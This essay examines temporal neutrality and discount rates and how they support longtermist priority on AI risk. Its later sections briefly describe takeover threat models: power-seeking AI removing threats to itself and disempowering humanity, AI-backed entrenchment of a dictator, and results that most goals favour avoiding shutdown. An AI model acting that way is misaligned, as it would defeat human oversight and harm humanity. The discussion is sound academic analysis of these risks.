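# Temporal neutrality as a premise of longtermist arguments about AI risk

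## What temporal neutrality says, and how Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit defended it

Temporal neutrality is the principle that the timing of a benefit or harm does not by itself affect its moral weight. On this view, a broken leg next year is as bad as an equally painful one in the year 2500. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey and the philosopher Derek Parfit all defended it.

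The principle is now often used in arguments for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists such as the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give full weight to the welfare of people who may live thousands or millions of years from now. Partly on that basis, they argue that the risks of artificial intelligence deserve priority, because advanced AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the loss from such a catastrophe would fall in the far future, so the argument depends on a premise about how much far-off welfare counts.

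### Within one life and between lives

In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, David Brink (2010) defines the principle for a single life. A temporally neutral person attaches "no normative significance per se to the temporal location of benefits and harms" and has equal concern for every part of the life. The qualifier "per se" leaves her free to respond to other things that matter and often vary with timing. She may prefer a fairly certain pleasure this year to a doubtful one in 2050, or spend more on her prime of life if the same money will bring her more happiness then. Brink also allows that a life which runs from misfortune to success may be better than one with the same ingredients in the opposite order. If so, she has reason to put the good things late, because that order makes the whole life better.

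Temporal neutrality is a matter of prudence within one life and of morality between lives. People put up with preventive dental care because of the prudential kind. The moral kind holds that the suffering of someone born in 2400 counts for as much as the same suffering today. Longtermists need only this moral claim, which a person can accept without being prudent. A man who always takes a small pleasure now over a larger one later may still believe that his great-grandchildren's pain counts as much as his own.

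The arguments for neutrality within a life do not automatically support neutrality between generations. Brink's main defence of neutrality within a life is that someone who gives up a little now for more later is compensated, because the same person receives the later benefit. A generation that makes sacrifices for the people of 2400 receives no such compensation. John Rawls and Robert Nozick pressed this point against utilitarianism, which balances one person's loss against another's gain. Their objection applies to trade-offs between any two people, including contemporaries, so it does not show that later people count for less. But longtermists cannot rely on the compensation argument, so they need a separate reason to think a person's date of birth is irrelevant.

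### Bias towards the near and bias towards the future

People depart from temporal neutrality in two ways. One is the bias towards the near, which Greene, in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, defines as a systematic preference for good things to come soon and bad things to come late. Parfit (1984) gives an example in *Reasons and Persons*. He decides that in five minutes he will wrench the plaster off his leg in one go, but when the moment comes he changes his mind and eases it off hair by hair. The preference reverses because people discount the next few minutes much more steeply than the same number of minutes a year away.

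The other departure from temporal neutrality is the bias towards the future, which means caring more about future pains and pleasures than past ones. In Parfit's example, with durations from Brink, a patient wakes in hospital knowing that he was due for a painful operation without anaesthetic, after which the doctors would make him forget it. The nurse cannot say whether he is the patient who had ten hours of surgery yesterday or the one who will have one hour later today. Most people in his position would hope to have had the ten hours yesterday, even though that means nine more hours of pain in their lives.

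A strictly neutral patient would hope for the one hour. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, argues from cases like this that Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong to call neutrality within a life common sense, even though Rawls agreed with him that rationality requires it. Brink replies that the preference for pain to be in the past is unstable, since the same patient prefers the one-hour operation if asked before he enters the hospital or after he leaves. Brink adds that the preference does not extend to disgrace. A man who cannot remember last night's office party would rather commit a small blunder this evening than learn that he committed a huge one last night. Brink also argues that the preference seems to vanish for other people's pain. A father who hears that his daughter is dying painfully in a remote village feels no relief on learning that she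 has already died.

Brink is not certain that these replies fully answer the case, but this makes little difference to longtermism. Every effect of a present choice lies in the future, so a preference for past over future pain never favours the people of 2030 over the people of 2400, whereas a bias towards the near can.

### Sidgwick's universal point of view

Utilitarians aim at the greatest happiness of all, and Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, asks who "all" includes. He counts animals, then turns to posterity. From a universal point of view, he writes, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". A utilitarian must therefore care about the interests of posterity as much as those of contemporaries, except insofar as the effects of our acts on later people, and the existence of those people, are less certain.

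Sidgwick gives his reason earlier in the book, where he treats good as a quantity made up of parts. One person's good consists of the goods of successive moments, and he finds it self-evident that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". Universal good likewise consists of the goods of all individuals. From what he calls the point of view of the Universe, no individual's good matters more than anyone else's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. Counting a person born in 2400 for less would require something about the date that makes their happiness a smaller part of the whole, and Sidgwick sees nothing about the date that does so.

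Sidgwick offers this as an intuition of reason, so he gives little further help to readers who do not share it. He concedes that there is no way to argue with an egoist who says only that his own happiness is his ultimate end. Argument becomes possible when the egoist adds that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe. Similarly, a person who discounts the future may simply care less about what happens in 2400, but the claim that it really matters less goes further and needs a justification.

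### Ramsey's two remarks

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed, among other things, that the nation does not discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "the weakness of the imagination", but gave no argument beyond this explanation of why people discount. The economist Arthur Pigou had said much the same.

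Ramsey had expressed a quite different view in 1925, in an after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society. He said that he pictured the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits, and that he applied the same perspective to time. The world would one day cool and everything would die, he said, but this was so far off that its present value, at a compound discount rate, was "almost nothing".

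The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* leave open whether Ramsey changed his mind or merely wrote what suited a journal. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, suspect that he adopted Pigou's utilitarian principles just to have a coherent moral framework. The two remarks may also be compatible, since Ramsey could be unmoved by the end of the world and still think that a nation planning its savings should not discount its descendants' enjoyment. In any case, his condemnation is weak testimony. His more useful contribution was a way to distinguish two kinds of discounting.

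### The Ramsey formula

Ramsey wrote that if he can borrow or lend at an interest rate r, he must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, because he can always swap one for the other. This can be true even if he cares equally about well-being in both years, since an extra pound may do him less good next year if he is richer by then.

Giving later well-being less weight only because it is later is pure time discounting. Giving later goods or money less weight, for any reason, is consumption discounting. Economists connect the two with what they call the Ramsey formula:

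r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate for later consumption, δ is the yearly rate of pure time discounting (which Ramsey wrote as ρ), and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 2, a 1% rise in someone's consumption lowers the good that one more pound does them by about 2%.

Beard and Kaczmarek point out that the formula does not appear in the 1928 paper, but it is easy to derive from it. Ramsey showed that in a community that saves the right amount, the good done by an extra pound falls each year at the rate r − δ. If consumption grows at rate g, this good also falls at the rate ηg. Setting the two rates equal gives the formula.

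Now let consumption grow by 2% a year and let η be 2. A temporally neutral planner sets δ at zero, so r is 4%. After 35 years people are twice as rich and an extra pound does them a quarter as much good, which is also what a 4% discount over 35 years comes to. A planner who adds 1% of pure time discounting gets a different result:

| | Weight of an extra pound in 35 years | Weight of an equal pain in 35 years |
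|---|---|---|
| δ = 0, so r = 4% | 0.25 | 1 |
| δ = 1%, so r = 5% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The neutral planner discounts the pound heavily but does not discount the pain. If consumption were shrinking by 1% a year, the same planner would use a discount rate of −2% and value a later pound more than a present one. So an economist can discount the benefits of a dam at 4% without rejecting temporal neutrality. Greene quotes the philosopher John Broome making the same point, that one can consistently discount commodities without discounting well-being.

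Even a positive δ may have nothing to do with time as such. Beard and Kaczmarek note that the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate policy used 0.1% a year, all of it to account for the chance that humanity goes extinct and the later benefits never arrive.

### Parfit's method

Parfit argued against pure time discounting in public policy. He reports that some people had seriously proposed that governments discount future deaths when they assess the disposal of nuclear waste. He observed that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. The two dates are 499 years apart, and 1.05⁴⁹⁹ is about 4 × 10¹⁰, so the billion deaths together count for less than a thirtieth of one death next year.

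Parfit was careless with the figure elsewhere. In Appendix F of the same book, and in his essay *The Further Future* (1983), he gives 400 years, where the factor is only about 2.8 × 10⁸ and the billion deaths still outweigh the one. The one death outweighs the billion only when the gap exceeds roughly 425 years. A lower rate only delays this, to about 2,100 years at 1%. The example is a strong objection to any constant rate, however small, but not to giving later people somewhat less weight and letting that weight level off.

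Appendix F offers a general method for dealing with the reasons people give for discounting. Find the real reason, and discount for that.

Predictions about the further future are often less likely to be correct, and Parfit agrees that we should discount for that. If we are confident that someone will find a cure for radiation sickness within four centuries, we may think a radiation leak in 400 years is a billion times less likely to kill, and be a billion times less concerned about it. We would be less concerned because the deaths will probably not happen, which doesn't justify saying that each would matter a billion times less if they did. Uncertainty also doesn't grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a discount for time will misstate even the probabilities.

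Of the arguments for discounting the future, Parfit found the one from opportunity cost hardest to assess. An earlier return is worth more because its owner can reinvest it. But nobody can reinvest the enjoyment of countryside that an airport would destroy, so this gives no reason to count next year's enjoyment above that of later years. Or suppose that a policy risks causing genetic deformities, and that a large sum would adequately compensate each victim. To compensate for a deformity in twenty years, we might need to invest only a tenth of that sum today. Later deformities are therefore cheaper to compensate for, but this does not mean they matter only a tenth as much, and the saving is irrelevant if nobody is going to pay the compensation.

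Another argument for discounting is that we expect our successors to be richer. Parfit accepts that an extra pound does less good to the rich, and that equal benefits may matter less when they go to people who are already better off. Both points justify discounting for wealth, which is roughly the ηg term in the Ramsey formula, but neither applies to later people who turn out to be poor.

Parfit likewise separates whether a government should follow voters who care less about the future from whether those voters are right. He also rejects arguments for discounting the future that appeal to excessive sacrifice or to special relations to our own descendants.

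Parfit's argument relies on a comparison between time and space. Our families and most of our fellow citizens tend to live near us, so distance also correlates with things that matter morally. Yet nobody proposes to discount harm by a certain percentage per yard. A man who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger cannot use the distance as an excuse. Parfit thinks that a discount rate for time is no more justified than one for distance.

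Parfit argues by elimination, so he rules out only the six reasons for discounting that he knew of, and a seventh might do better. But his argument shifted the burden of proof. Anyone who defends pure time discounting now has to give a reason that depends on time itself, rather than on probability, wealth or some other separate fact.

### What the principle leaves open

Temporal neutrality concerns how much benefits and harms count, given that they occur. It does not settle whether it is good to bring more people into existence. Immediately after his sentence about posterity, Sidgwick raises, as "a further question", how many future people there should be. To answer it, he needs the separate premise that utilitarians should maximise the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. This is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, summed over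 everyone who ever lives. Ramsey avoided the issue by assuming a population of constant size. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still hold that a child who will be born in 2400 whatever we do has the same claim on us as a child born today.

Temporal neutrality also does not imply that we should add welfare up. Ramsey listed as a separate assumption that enjoyments and sacrifices at different times can be added. An egalitarian who cares about how welfare is distributed across generations can be as neutral about dates as a utilitarian. If people fear that an undiscounted sum would demand too much of the present generation, Parfit recommends that they add a principle of fair distribution rather than give later benefits less weight.

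Temporal neutrality implies nothing about how far ahead anyone can see. Parfit asks for equal concern about the predictable effects of our acts, whether they come in one year or a thousand, and his examples, such as radioactive waste and the destruction of a species, are unusually predictable. Whether anyone can foresee how a decision about AI will affect people in the year 3000 is a factual question, and a person can accept temporal neutrality while believing that nobody can foresee this.

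## How the premise leads from the size of the future to a priority on AI risk

Longtermists combine temporal neutrality with an estimate of how many people are still to come and a claim about what money spent now can do for them. Neutrality alone doesn't give anyone a reason to work on AI. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) makes this combined argument in the most detail. A later version of the paper appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), but the figures below are from the 2021 version.

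Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the claim that effects on the far future, which they start about 100 years from now, matter most in today's most important decisions. They imagine a society that can spend money on anything, and compare the most good it can expect to do before that date with the most it can expect to do after. Their benchmark for the near future is insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. If some other spending does many times more good than that in the far future, without net harm in the near future, strong longtermism holds for this decision.

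### A vast expected population

The argument uses the expected number of future people, which is each possible number multiplied by its probability, then added up. Greaves and MacAskill work with three estimates:

| Estimate | Expected future lives | One way to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | Humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives per century |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, with 10²⁷ lives |
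| Main | 10²⁴ | A one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the Milky Way, with 10³⁶ lives |

They think any reasonable estimate is at least as high as the main one, because a small chance of a huge future raises the expected number of lives much more than a large chance of a short future lowers it. A 50% chance of immediate extinction would only halve the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years would multiply the restricted figure by about 100.

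The estimate therefore tends to depend mostly on the largest scenario that a person gives any credence to, and Greaves and MacAskill sympathise with readers who distrust this. The restricted figure of 10¹⁴ is the fairest test of their argument because it excludes space settlement and conscious software. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) reach the same figure, starting instead from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years.

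### Equal weight and persistent states

On the restricted estimate, all but one in ten thousand of these lives begin more than a century from now. Those later lives dominate the total only if they count fully, as temporal neutrality requires. Greaves and colleagues support neutrality with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. They think you should clearly save the two if nothing else differs.

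Even if the future is large and counts fully, it can't guide decisions if nobody can affect it. Most effects of an action may fade, or become so unpredictable that the expected difference between options shrinks to nothing. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept it for some decisions. For the important decisions, they respond with the idea of a persistent state, a condition the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. The wind blows the ball back and forth, but if it drops into a hole, it stays there.

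Extinction is the clearest persistent state, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Survival is also persistent, though less so. If the world may soon settle into one of two such states, and one is much better than the other, then shifting the odds between them now has an expected effect that does not fade.

Advanced AI could lead to persistent states in two ways. In a takeover, an AI system far more capable than people pursues its goals by gathering resources and removing threats to itself, and so kills or permanently suppresses humanity. In what Greaves and MacAskill call an entrenchment scenario, a dictator uses AI police and soldiers to end all opposition, then hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. Software does not age and is easy to copy, so either regime might last as long as civilisation does. (Neither needs to leave the future empty, which matters on views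 that see no loss in people never being born.)

The later years of a lasting effect count as much as the earlier ones only under temporal neutrality. To someone who discounts well-being at 1% a year, a tyranny that lasts a million years is hardly worse than one that lasts a thousand, because the years after the first thousand get almost no weight.

### The estimate for AI

Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They report that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%. They take 0.1% over the coming century as a highly conservative figure, and estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would eliminate at least 1% of that risk.

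One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001%, or 10⁻⁵. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹². Multiplied by 10¹⁴ lives, that is worth 100 lives, or 4,000 times as much as $100 of bednets. They make similar estimates for further asteroid detection and for pandemic preparedness:

| Expected lives saved per $100 | Restricted (10¹⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Main (10²⁴) |
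|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bednets on the restricted estimate, but its numbers have the least evidence behind them. The asteroid figures are based on astronomical surveys and known costs, whereas Greaves and MacAskill supply the 0.1% and the 1% themselves.

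The expert probabilities behind those numbers come from older surveys, published in 2008 and 2018, both with a median of 5%. In *Better Futures*, a later essay series from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill puts humanity's chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century above 80% and calls this view widely held. The remaining risk of less than 20% covers every cause, so his estimate is consistent with an AI risk of 10% or of the original 0.1%.

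Spending has changed more. Greaves and MacAskill called AI safety extremely neglected because only one major foundation made it a key focus, and that foundation spent under $30 million a year on it. Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a single non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, has received over $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. He also lists government institutes and AI companies that now work on the problem.

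Each extra dollar probably does less as spending grows. A commenter on the forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guesses that returns are now 10 to 100 times lower than for the first billion dollars. That would cut the 100 lives to between one and ten, still far more than bednets save. But Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* likewise distinguishes the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive kind.

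### How much discounting the argument can bear

Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of pure time discounting "near-essential" to their argument, and say that the argument would fail with even a modest positive rate. They do not say how high that rate would have to be. The calculations below start from the same inputs as theirs, but are not taken from their work.

Spread the restricted estimate evenly over a million years, which gives 10⁸ lives a year. Then discount each life at a yearly rate ρ, purely for being later. (This is the δ of the Ramsey formula. The sum ignores the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, which would act like a further discount.) The lives that begin after year 100 then have a combined weight of

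10⁸ × e^(−100ρ) / ρ

Multiplying by the change in risk that $100 buys gives the far-future benefit in discounted lives. In the last column, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% instead of 0.1%, and everything else is the same.

| Discount rate ρ | Lives per $100, 0.1% chance of catastrophe | Lives per $100, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.3% | 0.025 | 2.5 |
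| 1% | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| 2.7% | 0.0002 | 0.025 |

An annual discount rate of only 0.1% removes more than 99.9% of the value of the million years after the first century, leaving them worth about as much as 900 undiscounted years. At 1%, they are worth about as much as 37. The value of AI safety falls to that of bednets at a discount rate of about 0.3% if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and at about 2.7% if the chance is 10%.

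So it is fair to call the premise "near-essential" if AI risk is low and humanity stays small. But someone who thinks the risk is 10% can discount the future at 1% or 2% and still find that AI safety does more good after year 100 than bednets do now.

Discounting also changes which futures matter, because the case for AI safety then depends on the population becoming large soon, rather than mostly on the future being long. One of Greaves and MacAskill's figures is for an Earth that supports 10¹⁴ digital lives per century. If such a population existed from year 100 onwards, $100 spent on AI safety would be worth about 37 lives at a 1% discount rate, even with the 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the break-even rate would be about 6.4%. But if people settle the Milky Way in 100,000 years, all 10³⁶ lives there would together count for much less than one life at a discount rate of 0.1%.

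The torture example does less to rule out discounting than it seems to. The two victims in a hundred years outweigh the one in ten years at any annual discount rate below about 0.8%, so someone who discounts at 0.5% will agree with Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley about whom to save. But on the restricted estimate, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the same person will still choose to buy bednets over reducing AI risk.

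If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, spending on AI risk can save more lives than spending on bednets even without counting the far future. Each $100 then lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁰, which is worth 0.8 lives among the eight billion people alive today. At the 2.7% discount rate, everyone born after year 100 adds just 0.025 to that. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* reaches a similar result, with rough costs per current life saved of $375 for reducing AI risk and $4,500 for global health work such as bednets. If returns have fallen by a factor of 10 to 100, however, the 0.8 lives become 0.08 or 0.008, and bednets may again save more lives per dollar. A person can thus put AI first without being a longtermist, but the result then depends on numbers that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

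### Safety over speed

Neutrality also affects what longtermists want from AI development. If an advanced civilisation could fill the reachable universe with happy lives, every year of delay seems to waste an enormous number of them. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss for our local supercluster of galaxies at more than 10¹³ potential lives per second, assuming about ten billion biological humans could live around each star. His estimate for simulated minds was 10²⁹ per second. This seems to favour building powerful technology as fast as possible.

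Bostrom argued that, on the total view, reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we can affect last for years or decades. A delay therefore loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. He concluded that "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians should be to reduce existential risk.

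This exchange rate depends heavily on neutrality. Suppose that a settled universe would produce the same amount of good every year, and that more safety work would raise the chance of getting there from 99% to 100%. A neutral planner with a billion years ahead would wait up to ten million years for that increase. At an annual discount rate of 0.1%, the planner would wait up to ten years, and at 1% only one. Bostrom remarks that some discounting would not change his view that delay wastes an enormous amount. That is true, but even a small discount rate makes the choice between speed and safety a close one for the delays that governments and companies might consider.

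Neutrality also doesn't imply that existential risk should come before every other long-term aim. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other projects rival it in expected value even if strong longtermism is true. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill calculates that if humanity has at least an 80% chance of surviving the century, removing all the risk would raise the expected value of the future by at most a quarter. He also expects a surviving future to be less than a tenth as good as it could be, so there may be more to gain by improving it. Some of that work would also concern AI, but its aim would be to make the future better rather than to make survival more likely.

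### What the argument needs besides neutrality

Someone who gives equal moral weight to all times still needs a reason to think AI is dangerous. One of the main arguments is that AI systems will seek power. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, powerful AI agents will be feasible by 2070, and people will have strong incentives to build them. His other premises are that agents with the right aims will be much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to deploy, and that some agents with the wrong aims will seek power over humans on a scale that permanently disempowers humanity.

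Thorstad argues that although power would help agents with many different goals, it doesn't follow that they will seek it, let alone seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To expect a catastrophe, we need a reason to think that AI agents will lack such competing concerns or give them far too little weight.

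Thorstad finds the usual reasons too weak. Researchers have trained simple agents that learned the wrong goal, such as one that hoarded keys instead of opening chests. Thorstad replies that broadly trained systems understand instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a good answer in conversation shows that a model can recognise the right action, not that it will take it when working towards a goal.

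Thorstad has a better reply to the formal results of Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that in a certain sense most possible goals favour keeping options open, and so avoiding shutdown. They define "most" by counting the ways of rearranging an agent's values among outcomes. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Likewise, the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce each set of values.

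These objections weaken a leading argument for AI risk without showing that the risk is small. They also don't affect the entrenchment scenario, where the ambition comes from a human dictator. How much they matter to a longtermist depends on discounting, and temporal neutrality makes the case for prioritizing AI safety very hard to overturn by arguing about AI. On the restricted estimate, a neutral longtermist could lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to one in four million before AI safety did no better than bednets. With a discount rate of 0.1%, the two would be equal at about 0.03%.

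The argument also assumes that safety work helps more than it harms. If spending $1 billion on it had a 1% chance of preventing catastrophe and a 1% chance of causing one, the expected net benefit would be zero however many people were still to come. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. But they also raise a harder case, in which medieval longtermists might have spread Christianity by force, unaware that encouraging science would do far more good. Greaves and MacAskill suggest grouping all the possibilities we haven't thought of into a catch-all category and including it in the expected value. They do not explain how to value this category, and its value could determine whether the total is positive.

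Finally, the argument requires people to act on very small probabilities when the stakes are large enough. A donor who gives $100 has a one in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and even spending the full $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their treatment of tiny probabilities is controversial and may be essential to the argument. One reason to act on such chances is that if ten million donors each ignored their own, together they would ignore a chance of one in 100,000, which a government might well take seriously. One reason not to is that, if 10²⁴ people are still to come, $100 spent on anything that lowers the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ does more good than bednets, and nobody could tell a project that does this from one that does nothing.

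## Reasons for giving later welfare less weight, and the replies

### Disagreement among economists

Many of the economists who advise governments discount later well-being, and their best-known dispute about it concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern set pure time discounting at 0.1% a year, while William Nordhaus of Yale used 1.5%. After allowing for growth, Stern discounted consumption at 1.4% a year, and Nordhaus used a long-term rate of 4.5%. At those rates, $1,000 of climate damage a century from now counts as about $249 today for Stern and $12 for Nordhaus. Pure time discounting accounts for 1.4 of the 3.1 percentage points between them. The rest comes from the allowance for growth, the ηg term in the Ramsey formula, which two temporally neutral planners could also disagree about.

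Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match market returns on capital, and he complained that Stern's impartiality came from British utilitarianism. Andreas Mogensen points out in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (2019) that Rawls, perhaps the leading critic of utilitarianism, also saw no grounds for pure time discounting. Market returns are poor evidence of how much later welfare should count, because they partly reflect how impatient living people are about their own lives, and people who will live in 2400 can't take part in today's markets.

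In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) wrote to 627 scholars who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, to find out where economists disagree. They asked each to imagine advising an international organisation on projects that affect later generations, and to give a single long-term figure for each part of the Ramsey formula. Of the 180 who gave a rate of pure time discounting, more chose zero than any other figure, and 38% chose 0.1% or less. But the median was 0.5%, and a few high answers, up to 8%, helped to pull the mean up to 1.1%. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and the future population is small, bednets become a better choice than AI safety once the rate exceeds about 0.3%, so an economist with the median view would buy bednets.

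The survey shows that temporal neutrality is controversial among the people governments consult. It would also be evidence about the right rate if the respondents were good judges of the moral question and had all answered the same question. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, doubt that economists have special expertise in ethics. They put the same questions to philosophers who had written on discounting and got a median rate of 0.075%, though only 14 gave a figure.

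The economists also meant different things by their answers, so their reasons are more informative than their numbers. One wanted a rate of about 0.2% to reflect the risk of catastrophe, which someone who is temporally neutral can accept. Another wanted some deference to people's own preferences, which concerns whether a government should follow its citizens rather than whether later welfare matters less.

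### Excessive sacrifice

A neutral planner may ask a great deal of people alive now, as Ramsey saw in 1928. He assumed that there is a highest rate of enjoyment a nation can reach, which he called Bliss, and asked how fast it should save to get there. Saving more makes each year on the way poorer but shortens the journey. The total shortfall is smallest when

amount saved × enjoyment from an extra pound = Bliss − present enjoyment

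Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that earns £500 a year. On his made-up scale, Bliss is 8, spending £200 gives an enjoyment of 3, and at that level an extra pound adds about 1/60. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, because 300/60 and 8 − 3 both equal 5. The family should therefore save 60% of its income, which Ramsey admitted is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

The economist Kenneth Arrow used a similar result to argue for discounting. In the simplest model of growth, output is proportional to capital, the future is endless, and consumption grows at r times the share of income saved. Under the Ramsey formula, consumption should grow at (r − δ)/η, so the best share to save is (r − δ)/(ηr). For a neutral planner, δ is zero and the share is 1/η, or two-thirds if η is 1.5. Arrow put the required share at two-thirds or more and, as Mogensen reports, called it an "incredible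 and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

Discounting later welfare reduces how much the present generation must save. If r is 5%, a δ of 2% lowers the required share of income from two-thirds to 40%. But a neutral planner can lower it to 25% by setting η at 4, which gives less weight to extra consumption for later people because they will be richer. Arrow's result therefore depends on a view about inequality as well as on neutrality.

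Parfit replied that we should limit the sacrifice and keep the weights equal. Suppose that for the same sacrifice we could prevent either a small catastrophe soon or a large one much later. A limit on sacrifice gives us no reason to choose the small one, since preventing the large one demands nothing extra, but a discount rate might wrongly lead us to do so.

Such a limit would hardly affect spending on AI safety, since $1 billion is about 0.001% of the world's yearly output. It could matter more for the very long delays a neutral planner might accept for safety, since the people who lived through them could reasonably object that this was too much to ask.

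### Endless futures

Ramsey needed the idea of Bliss because welfare added up over an endless future may come to infinity whatever we do. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that the difficulty goes deeper. He proved that no complete ranking of endless futures can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Swapping the welfare of two generations leaves an outcome exactly as good, which is a form of temporal neutrality.
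- An outcome is better if it is better for some generation and worse for none.
- The ranking has no sudden jumps. If outcomes exactly as good as A come ever closer to B, for all generations at once, then B is as good as A.

Here are two streams of welfare, A and B, with a rearrangement of A:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
| B | 1 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
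| A rearranged | 1 | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ |

All three rows are the same from generation 6 onwards and continue forever. B is better than A because generation 1 gains and nobody loses. The last row only rearranges A's welfare levels, so a neutral planner must judge the two equally good. The last row differs from B only in that four generations are each worse off by a quarter.

Suppose the later generations include a ladder with a thousand steps from 0 to 1, another with a million steps, and so on without end. Using these ladders, the planner can raise generation 1's welfare to 1 while a thousand others lose a thousandth each, or a million others lose a millionth each. These rearrangements come as close to B as we like, and each is exactly as good as A. If the ranking has no jumps, A must be as good as B, but B is better.

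Any positive discount rate, however small, removes the contradiction. A rate of 0.0001% a year is enough, and at that rate the weight of a life takes about 700,000 years to halve. Diamond's theorem therefore doesn't support a rate high enough to threaten the case for AI safety. A person can also avoid the contradiction and stay neutral by allowing jumps in the ranking, or by accepting that some pairs of endless futures can't be ranked.

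If humanity has a last generation, the contradiction disappears, because adding up welfare then meets all three conditions. A thousand losses of a thousandth cancel the gain to generation 1, so the rearranged stream has the same total as A, and B's total is higher by 1. Greaves and MacAskill use only finite estimates. But someone who gives any credence to an endless future still needs a way to compare such futures, and multiplying values by probabilities won't help if some of the values are infinite.

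### Kin and contemporaries

Stern rejected almost all pure time discounting but thought one ethical argument for it had "some traction". People may care more about their own children than about strangers, and each later generation is less closely related to us. Mogensen defends this idea as "discounting for kinship". He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have lower moral status or that everybody should put her first. In the same way, we might favour our grandchildren over the people of 2400 without thinking that a birth date makes anyone less important.

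Parfit objected that kinship doesn't permit us to inflict grave harms on distant descendants. Mogensen answers with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one person. Many people think diverting it is permissible, but not if that person is your own child, so relationships seem to affect the ethics of harm. The example shows that we have extra reason to protect our children, but not that we owe strangers less protection than usual.

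Parfit also objected that a kinship discount has to level off. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so a remote descendant can't count for less than a stranger alive today, and a constant discount rate eventually breaks this rule. Mogensen agrees and gives up the constant rate. A society may then make plans that it can foresee its successors will want to reverse. Mogensen sees nothing wrong with such reversals, which economists usually treat as irrational, because the successors will be different people with different loyalties.

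Mogensen then asks how low a person's weight could go. A discount rate of 1.5% reduces it to about 1/1,710 over 500 years. Anyone who accepts that must also be willing to favour one of their own over 1,710 living strangers, which strikes him as excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

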